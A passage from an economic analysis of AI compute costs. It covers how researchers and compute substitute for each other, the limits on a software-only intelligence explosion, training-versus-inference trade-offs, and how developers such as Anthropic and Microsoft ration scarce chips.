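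Their other tests also weaken the raw-compute result.

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all of these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. But calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute weak complements instead of substitutes. The estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so it is statistically compatible with 1.

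Another difficulty is endogeneity, which arises when something outside the equation moves both the cause and the effect. For example, better software could let each researcher use more chips. Companies would then buy more compute per researcher and also pay researchers more, making it look as if the higher wages had caused the extra compute. To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu used the local wage for skilled workers as an instrument, a variable that should affect the compute-to-labor ratio only through relative prices. Using it made little difference to the results, but it may not be a clean instrument, because a technology boom raises local wages and also brings AI companies the money to buy chips. In the frontier-experiment version, the instrument is also slightly too weak by the usual rule of thumb.

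The biggest change of the period was the discovery that larger models work better, which made companies want more compute at any given price. This is a rise in γ in the formula. Compute was getting cheaper at the same time, so a rising γ looks like a high σ. Statistics can't separate the two effects, because the data cover only four companies, about three-quarters of the data come from two of them, and most of the series trend upward.

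A σ near zero for raw compute is also hard to believe. Compute per researcher has grown enormously, so if the two had to be used in fixed proportions, most chips would now be useless for lack of researchers. But developers keep seeking more compute while paying very high salaries, which suggests that more of either input still helps. For planning, a σ between 0 and 1 seems reasonable in the first year after a price change, when staff and projects are mostly fixed, and perhaps 1 to 1.5 over several years.

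### If the price of compute doubles

Suppose a developer spends $60 million a year on research compute and $40 million on researchers, and then the price of compute doubles while wages stay the same. The ratio of compute to labor changes by a factor of 2^(−σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The ratio of compute spending to labor spending changes by a factor of 2^(1−σ), because each unit of compute costs twice as much.

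| σ | Compute per researcher, compared with before | Compute's share of cost (before: 60%) | Extra cost of the same research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 75% | 60% |
| 0.89 | 0.54 | 62% | 53% |
| 1.49 | 0.36 | 52% | 47% |
| 2.58 | 0.17 | 33% | 38% |

If the price of compute doubles and the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 2.58, compute per researcher falls to a sixth of its previous level and labor's share of cost rises from 40% to 67%. If σ is zero, compute per researcher stays the same and labor's share falls to 25%. Research becomes considerably more expensive in both cases, so a developer with a fixed $100 million budget does 28% less of it when σ is 2.58 and 38% less when σ is zero.

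In the high-σ case, the developer would maintain the same research effort by cutting its compute by about 62% and employing 2.3 times as many researchers. Wages would rise if its rivals tried the same thing. It could hardly hire that many people within a year, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to apply a long-run elasticity to next quarter's budget.

### When AI does the research

These calculations assume that people supply the labor, which is less and less true. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI had reported in September that the median was a little more than $600 in mid-August. Emberson estimated that this use was doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly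 every month*).

AI's share of OpenAI's labor cost depends on what the chips could otherwise have earned. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, AI at list price makes up 38% of the combined cost of researcher and AI. That is the better figure if OpenAI is turning away customers who would have paid the list price. If it has spare chips, and running the models costs a quarter of the list price, AI's share is 13%.

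When an AI system does the research, its wage is the price of the compute it runs on. If a day of its work takes c units of compute at price r, its daily wage w is c × r, so w/r is c. A rise in r leaves that ratio unchanged, so a fully automated developer would keep the same mix of experiments and AI labor whatever the elasticity of substitution σ is. The cost of that mix would rise in proportion to r.

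The table again shows the effect of doubling the compute price on the same $100 million budget, assuming that people and AI systems share the labor in fixed proportions.

| AI's share of labor spending before the rise | Extra cost of the same research, σ = 0 | Extra cost, σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 38% |
| Half | 80% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

When half the labor is automated, the two values of σ give almost the same result. As AI takes over research, the automated share therefore matters more than σ for estimating the effect of a price rise.

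If compute prices rose, a developer could give some work back to people. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Speeding up the training by 1% took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labor. The best agents were cheaper than people only for budgets of up to about $3,000, after which they found no further improvements. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, although METR thinks its setup wasted compute by giving the agents constant access to four H100 servers. If an agent could achieve the 1% speedup for $1,500, doubling compute prices would raise that to $3,000. A person might then be cheaper, depending on how many experiments that person also needed.

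The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey of 101 OpenAI research employees. To keep their AI agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's people or 30% of its compute. These answers allow a rough check on γ, the weight of compute in research. If σ is 1, the two losses are equally bad when γ is about 0.59, close to compute's 60% share in the worked example. Each loss would then cut research effort by about a fifth, so respondents placed a substantial but limited value on the agents, which were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

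### Can better judgment save compute?

More labor can replace experiments only if it leads to better choices about which ones to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same one every time, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

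The compute multiplier is the compute an expert needs to reach a certain score divided by the compute a model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 20 GPU-hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

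For a developer whose work resembled these tasks, replacing the expert with Opus 5.5 would more than offset a doubling of compute prices, since each result would take 2.3 times less chip time. The saving would probably be smaller at a frontier developer. Forty H100-hours cost only about $110, and the tasks give quick, clear feedback, whereas a frontier-scale experiment can cost millions and take weeks. The multiplier also measures time saved on one chip, and running two chips side by side isn't equivalent to running one for twice as long, because a researcher learns from each result before designing the next experiment. The models' final scores, regardless of compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

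Deciding what to investigate is a different skill from solving a well-defined problem. *rTaste* (2026) had agents read a recent paper and propose five inexpensive follow-up experiments, and found them weaker at judging their own proposals. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. So far, there is more evidence that AI can save compute on a well-defined problem than that it can avoid wasting compute on the wrong one.

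### How much faster could AI research become?

Some researchers expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without any additional chips. Compute might prevent this, because millions of AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. With research compute fixed and the 60:40 cost split from before, multiplying labor by m multiplies research effort by

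[0.6 + 0.4 × m^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.89 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 71 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | none |
| 2.58 | 3.7 | 26 | none |

Values of σ just above and just below 1 give similar results for any realistic amount of labor, even though the mathematical boundary at 1 is sharp. At σ = 0.89, the limit is 71, but a millionfold increase in labor reaches only 26.

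More research effort leads to an explosion only if discoveries don't become harder to make too quickly. Whitfill and Wu write the yearly improvement in algorithms as θ × A^φ × F^λ. A is the current quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. An explosion then requires

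- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1
- φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, if σ is exactly 1
- φ > 1, if σ is below 1.

With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, for example, a σ of 2.58 leads to an explosion, but a σ of 0.89 doesn't. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible because it would lead to an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers. Still, a σ below 1 rules out only endless acceleration. At a σ of 0.89, a hundredfold increase in labor would make research effort almost five times as large, which would be a big change for a competitor or regulator to handle.

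*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the labor side in more detail, treating research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. For an intelligence explosion, AI has to become able to do more of the tasks and also need less compute for each one, because otherwise a fixed number of chips can't run enough AI researchers. In 200,000 simulations with varied assumptions, both kinds of progress were fast enough for an explosion in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations. On the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and an explosion requires slightly more than 2 times.

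Tadepalli's σ, with a central value of 0.61, measures substitution between research tasks, so it isn't comparable with Whitfill and Wu's 2.58. Substitution between tasks matters because slower tasks can hold up the rest. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write code for serving models. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. Adding it could only make an intelligence explosion harder to reach, and much harder if experiments and labor are complements.

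Observed progress doesn't yet show whether more research labor can replace compute. Agent working time per researcher at OpenAI grew 11-fold between May and October 2026. On OpenAI's internal version of an Epoch AI index of model capabilities, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure for frontier models was 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is higher, but by far less than the increase in labor. However, most of that labor arrived too recently to have affected many released models. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but so much new compute had arrived that it was hard to tell how much the agents had contributed. Two economists, summarizing for METR (2026) a paper they wrote with seven others on AI that improves itself, list experiments and compute among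 the possible bottlenecks. They don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The price of compute doesn't appear in any of these conditions for an explosion, but it affects the speed of research by limiting how many AI researchers and experiments a budget can pay for. If a fully automated developer has a fixed budget and the price doubles, it can afford half as many of each, so its research effort halves at any σ. Algorithmic progress would initially be 50% slower if λ is 1, and about 29% slower if λ is 0.5.

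## Choosing model size and running time when the price changes

A developer facing a higher compute price can also change its budget, the size of the models it trains and how long they run for each answer. The best response depends on how much capability an extra unit of compute adds.

### Diminishing returns to compute

Researchers usually measure a language model's quality by its loss, the average error in its predictions of the next token. Some of this error is unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, called excess loss, shrinks as training compute C grows. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the usual power law:

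excess loss = A × C^(−α),

where researchers estimate the constants A and α from experiments. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for training tokens. If a developer divides its compute between the two in the best way, α is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Each halving then multiplies the compute needed by about 90.

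A small improvement in accuracy per step can still matter a lot on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

### How much compute to buy

Suppose that C units of compute produce a value of V × C^b, where V sets the scale and b, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly returns diminish. At a price of r per unit, the developer's profit is V × C^b − r × C. It should keep buying until the last unit adds exactly as much value as it costs:

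V × b × C^(b−1) = r, which gives C = (Vb/r)^(1/(1−b)).

If b = 0.5, V = $200 million and the price is $1 million per unit, the developer buys 10,000 units (100²) for $10 billion, which produce $20 billion of value. If the price doubles, it buys a quarter as much compute, 2,500 units (50²), and spends half as much, $5 billion.

| b | Price elasticity, −1/(1−b) | Compute after the price doubles | Spending after the price doubles |
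|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.1 | 46% | 93% |
| 0.5 | −2 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | −5 | 3% | 6% |

With b = 0.1, the developer cuts its compute by about half and spends almost as much as before. The first units of compute are very valuable and later ones add very little, so the developer has no reason to change its budget much.

The elasticity in this formula is always below −1, so a price rise reduces spending. This result follows from the assumed shape of the value curve, so it isn't evidence about real developers. A company that needs a certain amount of compute to serve customers it has already signed may have an elasticity of −0.5 and spend more when the price rises.

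Estimating b is also hard. Scaling laws give the effect of compute on loss, not on revenue. Under the formula, compute spending is a share b of the value produced. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts put compute at 58% of revenue, which would suggest a b of 0.58. But in 2025 the company spent more on compute than it earned, because it was buying compute to earn revenue in later years. Those figures would put b above 1, where the formula has no finite answer.

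V can also change. The amount of compute a developer buys depends on V/r, so if better models double the value of compute while its price doubles, the developer buys as much as before and spends twice as much. Something like this happened in 2026. Because customers compare models, each developer may also lose less revenue than the formula predicts if every developer cuts its training compute by the same proportion.

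### Smaller models or longer answers

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training takes three times as much per token because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much compute as making the prediction. Running a model has therefore used as much compute as training it once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

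Developers can shift compute between training and running in either direction. One way is to train a smaller model on more text, which costs more at first but makes every later token cheaper. Chinchilla's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter minimizes training compute alone. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the compute for running the model:

total compute = 6ND + 2NQ,

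where Q is the number of tokens the model will process in its lifetime. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and a Q of 10 trillion, they found that a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text would need 28% less compute in total.

The break-even point is the extra training compute divided by the saving per token. With the 6ND and 2N approximations, Zhao and Ren's formula for it becomes

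Q* = 3 × (N_S × D_S − N_L × D_L) ÷ (N_L − N_S),

where S stands for the small model and L for the large one. For the two models above, Q* is about 1.6 times the number of tokens the larger model trained on.

Shrinking models has limits. In *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson calculated from the Chinchilla law that a developer could cut running compute about fivefold by using 16 times as much compute for training. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that they kept improving, but more slowly than scaling laws fitted to shorter runs had predicted. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites the supply of useful text as the main limit on shrinking models, and gives the example of a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters that was trained on 12 trillion tokens, 1,200 times the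 Chinchilla amount.

The opposite choice is to train with less compute and let the model reason for longer or try several times. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To reach 70%, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the two numbers differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Running compute probably increases by less than that, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters.

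Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and writes 10,000 tokens per answer, which takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the developer cuts training compute by 90% and keeps the model the same size, but the model then needs 14 times as many tokens per answer, the developer saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training and uses an extra 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on each answer. The smaller training run uses less compute overall if the model will give fewer than about 3.5 billion answers. A popular assistant would pass that number quickly, but a specialized research model might never reach it.

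The amount of training compute that longer running can replace depends on the task. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that where a computer can check answers with little computation, as with formal proofs, a millionfold increase in running compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. For most language tasks, they expected running compute to replace only about a tenfold increase in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that in every period, scores leveled off beyond a certain number of tokens. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a ninth as much compute.

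A developer can also combine the two methods by using a small, long-trained model that tries many times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, tested this on 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. In one comparison, where all the models had the same compute for training and for running, a 37-million-parameter model could make 27 attempts at each question and a 455-million-parameter model could make two. On a word-prediction test, the small model got at least one attempt right 49.9% of the time and the larger one 27.3%. This measure assumes that somebody can pick out the right attempt without extra work, which is rarely true outside mathematics and programming. The models were also far smaller than those frontier developers sell, so the result is better evidence for a shift towards smaller, longer-trained models than for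 how large that shift should be.

### Which price changes alter the choice

If training and running compute both cost r per FLOP, the total cost is r × (6ND + 2NQ). A change in r multiplies the cost of every option by the same factor, so the cheapest combination of N and D for a given quality and amount of use stays the same. In the example above, the break-even point is 3.5 billion answers whether a GPU-hour costs $2 or $20.

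More expensive compute favors a smaller model if the developer settles for lower quality. For a given quality, however, the best model may be larger than before if higher token prices lead customers to use it less, because there is then less reason to spend extra on training a small one.

The choice does change when compute for training and compute for running the model have different prices. Large training runs need many chips in one place with fast connections, while a developer can run a model on smaller groups of chips, including older ones. At the prices given earlier, peak FLOP cost about 65% more under Google's deal with SpaceX than on an H100 rented in October 2026. If the developer in the example trained the model at the SpaceX price and ran it at the H100 price, the break-even point would rise from 3.5 billion to 5.7 billion answers.

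Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives a rule for how best to divide compute between training a model and running it. If β orders of magnitude more training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of running compute, the developer should use a share α/(α+β) of its compute for training and the rest for running. Suppose β is 1, α is 2 and the developer has split 300 units evenly. Raising training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cutting running compute by 0.2 keeps performance the same and lowers the total to about 283. At the split the rule gives, 200 units for training and 100 for running, no such trade lowers the total.

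When training and running compute have different prices, the rule applies to shares of spending, as in the σ = 1 case for researchers and compute. If α is 1.2 and β is 1, based on Ruiloba Portilla's token counts, training should take 55% of spending. If only training compute doubles in price, the cheapest way to keep the same performance is to use 27% less of it and 46% more running compute. Total cost then rises by 46%.

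Epoch AI concluded from the rule that spending on training models and spending on running them should usually be within a factor of ten of each other. Anthropic's accounts loosely fit this, since in the first half of 2026 serving its models probably cost at most about five times as much as final training runs.

Rental prices per FLOP understate the cost of generating text, because chips often wait for data while doing it. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text. For a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that processes 2 trillion tokens in service, they calculated that the best alternative would save only about 1% of the FLOP. In dollars, however, the Chinchilla-style model cost 36% more than the cheapest alternative. Larger batches and newer software have since raised chip speeds in text generation above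 1% of peak, so the cost gap is probably smaller now.

Older chips aren't always a cheap way to run models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. This fits the earlier evidence that FLOP ratings understate the value of newer chips for running models. An old H100 is more likely to be good value for a small model, or for work that can wait. If a developer's training chips could otherwise serve its customers, training and serving have the same opportunity cost, whatever prices the rental contracts set.

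### Does better efficiency reduce spending?

Improving algorithms has the same effect as cutting the price of compute. If new methods make each FLOP do A times as much as before, the effective price falls from r to r/A. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has fallen about threefold a year. The lowest cost per FLOP rose by about a quarter between January and August 2026. If algorithms improved at Epoch AI's estimated rate over those seven months, the compute needed for a given result fell by almost half, so the effective price fell by about a third.

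Epoch AI argued that efficiency gains were more likely to raise total spending than reduce it. Better methods improve what a developer gets from its largest training runs, which makes those runs more attractive. They also make AI cheaper to use, so customers can give it more of the work that people or other products do. Many commentators predicted in early 2025 that efficiency gains would reduce demand for chips, after DeepSeek's V3 matched leading models with about a tenth of their training compute.

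In the purchase formula, the number of chips a developer buys depends heavily on the returns to compute. If efficiency triples and the market price stays the same, the developer buys three times as many chips when b = 0.5, but only 13% more when b = 0.1. Spending can't fall under this formula because the elasticity is assumed to be below −1. If the elasticity were −0.5 instead, tripling efficiency would cut spending by about 42%.

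As evidence, Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This shows that efficiency gains aren't always followed by lower spending, but it doesn't show that they caused the increase. Developers had also discovered that larger models were much more useful, and would probably have spent more even if algorithms hadn't improved.

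Epoch AI also describes how spending on computers changed as computing became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006. Spending rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP. One likely reason is that most people and companies already had the computers they needed.

AI spending could follow the same path if customers get all the AI they want, or if better methods make existing abilities cheaper without improving the best models. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, mostly has that effect. But if AI could do all the work people do, Epoch AI expects companies to spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. In the United States, that would raise spending on computing hardware from about 0.6% of GDP to about 60%.

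Efficiency is therefore most likely to raise total spending while better models keep opening up new uses. By late 2026 they still were.

### The price of reaching a given score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, taking the lowest price available for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark (a standard test) to get the price of running it. This accounts for the long reasoning that newer models do, which comparing token prices alone would miss. The largest sample, for the GPQA Diamond benchmark, had 138 prices for 93 models.

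They then estimated how the price of a given score changed over time. Their main sample leaves out any model that had a higher price and a lower score than an earlier one. To see how much progress came with higher spending, they also measured the improvement in scores with and without holding the price of a run fixed.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for a given score (90% confidence interval) | Reduction in measured progress when price is held fixed |
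|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 48% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 19% |

About half of the progress on science questions came with higher spending per run, but much less of the progress in mathematics and programming did. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, improved mathematics and programming without directly raising running costs. The programming result rests on only 13 prices, and its interval includes no progress.

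The figure of one-half also depends on which models are included. For the seven models that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, holding the price fixed made no difference to the rate of improvement. Seven models are too few to separate the effects of time and price. The estimate from the larger sample is better, but it shows only a positive correlation between spending and scores.

For openly available models, which many companies can host, the price of reaching a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall that remains after allowing for cheaper hardware, roughly threefold a year, to better algorithms. Meanwhile, the price of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

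Other estimates have prices falling much faster. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given performance fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, and Ruiloba Portilla calculated a median of 73-fold for the full cost of running a collection of tests. Such estimates depend heavily on the starting point. One of Ruiloba Portilla's averages was 32,000-fold a year, but only 27-fold after excluding the score level that began with o1, OpenAI's very expensive first reasoning model. For planning, 5- to 10-fold a year is a better main assumption because it counts all the tokens and comes from a larger sample of models.

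### Will running costs remain a burden?

METR has found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is growing exponentially. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasts based on this trend leave out a key number, the cost of the work. An agent that could do a week's work but cost more than a person's wages for that week would have little effect on the economy.

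Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to a broader argument by Ord, who thinks RL improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, a developer pays for that reasoning each time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users.

Ord estimated the returns from charts that OpenAI published for o1. Increasing running compute 100-fold raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute.

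Epoch AI agrees that the hardest new tasks often need long and expensive reasoning, but expects the cost of any given task to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

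The reply also questions the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, there were few data points, and better RL methods can more than double the improvement from a given increase in compute. Frontier models kept improving at least as fast as before through October 2026, so poor returns to RL hadn't yet slowed progress, although developers were also adding a great deal of compute.

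Costs may fall more slowly in future. Epoch AI expects that models below some size will never make good general agents, and notes that distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Ord's concern applies most strongly to companies that always need the best model, since the price of running it has been rising. A customer who needs only a fixed level of ability benefits from the falling prices that Epoch AI describes. If better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for that ability threefold a year, a doubling of compute prices would cancel out about eight months of that progress.

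## Dividing scarce compute between customers and research

Cheaper answers don't help a developer much if it has no spare chips to produce them on. A developer short of compute, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in 2026, has to decide how to use each megawatt, and the rent it pays is the wrong basis for that decision.

### What a megawatt is worth inside the company

Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* points out that electricity costs little compared with AI chips, so no owner leaves them idle to save power. The cost that matters is therefore the opportunity cost.

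Suppose a developer rents 100 megawatts at $13 million each per year. A megawatt that serves customers earns $50 million and has $10 million in costs besides rent, so it adds $40 million before rent. At current token prices, customers would use 60 megawatts. The first megawatt of research adds $100 million to the company's value, and each additional one adds $1 million less than the one before.

The developer should give megawatts to research until the next one would be worth only $40 million there, the same as it would bring in from customers. Research then gets 60 megawatts and customers get 40, which leaves 20 megawatts of customer demand unmet. The internal value of a megawatt, meaning what one more would add in its best use, is $40 million, about three times the rent.

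A common mistake is to charge research teams the rental price of compute. At that price, $13 million per megawatt, they would ask for 87 megawatts, leaving 13 for customers. The company would be about $360 million a year worse off than with the best split.

If the annual rent rises from $13 million to $20 million per megawatt, the developer pays $700 million more a year, but the best split of its 100 megawatts stays the same. The increase does reduce the total compute it wants, from at least 147 megawatts to about 140. It would give up some of the capacity it has only if the rent rose above $40 million, or if it could sublet for more than that.

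In practice nobody knows the value of research this precisely, partly because the profit comes later. A developer that wants a 20% yearly return needs a megawatt of research to add $48 million of profit if the profit comes after one year, or about $58 million if it comes after two. But cutting research can reduce revenue quickly, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old.

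### What companies cut

Microsoft has been unusually open about how it divides its GPUs. Its cloud business, Azure, grew more slowly than investors expected in a quarter when customers wanted more capacity than it offered. Stratechery quotes the finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that Microsoft's own Copilot products get GPUs first, then research and product development, and Azure gets the rest. Hood said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs Microsoft added over two quarters. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained that Microsoft's own products have higher gross margins and that their customers are worth more over time.

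Meta seems to face this problem too, now that finished capacity is so valuable. Patel expects that Meta could rent compute to Anthropic or OpenAI for $25–50 million per megawatt, income it gives up when it uses the chips itself. Stratechery argues that Meta doesn't face the problem, because it has no cloud business competing for the chips it needs for consumers.

OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video-generation tool, in early 2026 to free compute for its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has likewise said that the company lacked the compute to pursue some projects. Neither source gives the amount of compute involved. Stratechery argues that ChatGPT could also face pressure to give up compute, since businesses would pay well for agents running on the chips that now serve consumers.

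Anthropic limited its customers' use instead. In April 2026, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected, and Anthropic said dealing with the shortage was a top priority.

### Did Anthropic hold back Mythos for security or for lack of chips?

Also in April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but gave access only to selected organizations. It said it limited access for security reasons. Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted defenders to use the model before attackers had anything similar.

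Stratechery accepts that a model like Mythos is dangerous, or that a later one will be, but infers from the timing that the compute shortage may have been another reason for limiting access to it. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models, and some customers were complaining that Claude had become worse. Adding Mythos to flat-fee subscriptions would have increased the load without bringing in much more money.

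Stratechery also suggests a commercial motive, since fewer users would make Mythos harder to copy, which would help Anthropic keep its prices high. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

The shortage explains why Anthropic kept Mythos out of flat-fee subscriptions, but not why it didn't sell access to anyone willing to pay a very high price per token. A high price would also have limited usage, while bringing in more revenue. Security explains the selective access better. Patel complained in the later interview that Anthropic still restricted what customers could do with Mythos, even for work such as making AI models run faster. A lack of chips doesn't easily explain restrictions on particular kinds of work.

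The compute shortage made withholding Mythos cheaper because older models could earn money on the same chips. If Mythos would have earned $60 million per megawatt and the older models earned $50 million, withholding it cost $10 million per megawatt. If the chips had sat idle instead, withholding it would have cost the full $60 million, minus running costs.

### Why developers ration instead of raising prices

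Raising a flat fee is a poor way to reduce use. Suppose subscribers pay $100 a month, and a light user consumes $20 of chip time while a heavy user consumes $300. If the fee rises to $150, the light user may cancel, while the heavy user stays and uses as much as before. A usage limit would affect only the heavy user.

Metered pricing, which charges for each token, also affects heavy users. *Rising AI demand sees supplies dwindle and costs rise* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Anthropic's move to metered charges for business customers could triple the bills of some of the heaviest users. If their average price per token tripled and their price elasticity of demand was −0.5, they would cut their use by about 42% and pay about 73% more. They might cut their use further, because an extra token cost them nothing under the flat fee.

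A developer that charges by the token can raise its prices until demand matches its capacity. In September 2026 Anthropic instead introduced two cheaper models. Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as attributing these reductions to both lower prices and better efficiency. Better efficiency frees chips, but a company interested only in reducing excess demand would have kept its prices up.

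Competition is the most likely reason. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long contract and could leave at any time, and five of them brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*). Customers who stay have also become much more valuable. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which normally means existing customers spend nine times as much as a year earlier.

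At that growth rate, a customer that pays $1 million this year will pay $9 million next year. A 30% price rise would bring in an extra $300,000 this year, but if it created a 10% chance of losing the customer, the expected loss of revenue next year would be $900,000. The argument for low prices will weaken as growth slows, since spending can't keep growing ninefold every year.

Usage limits also annoy customers, but the developer can choose which customers to limit. For example, it can limit subscribers while still serving a company that might soon sign a large contract. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it makes these decisions. In its amended filing, it says it assigns capacity where it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

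### Is research getting a larger share?

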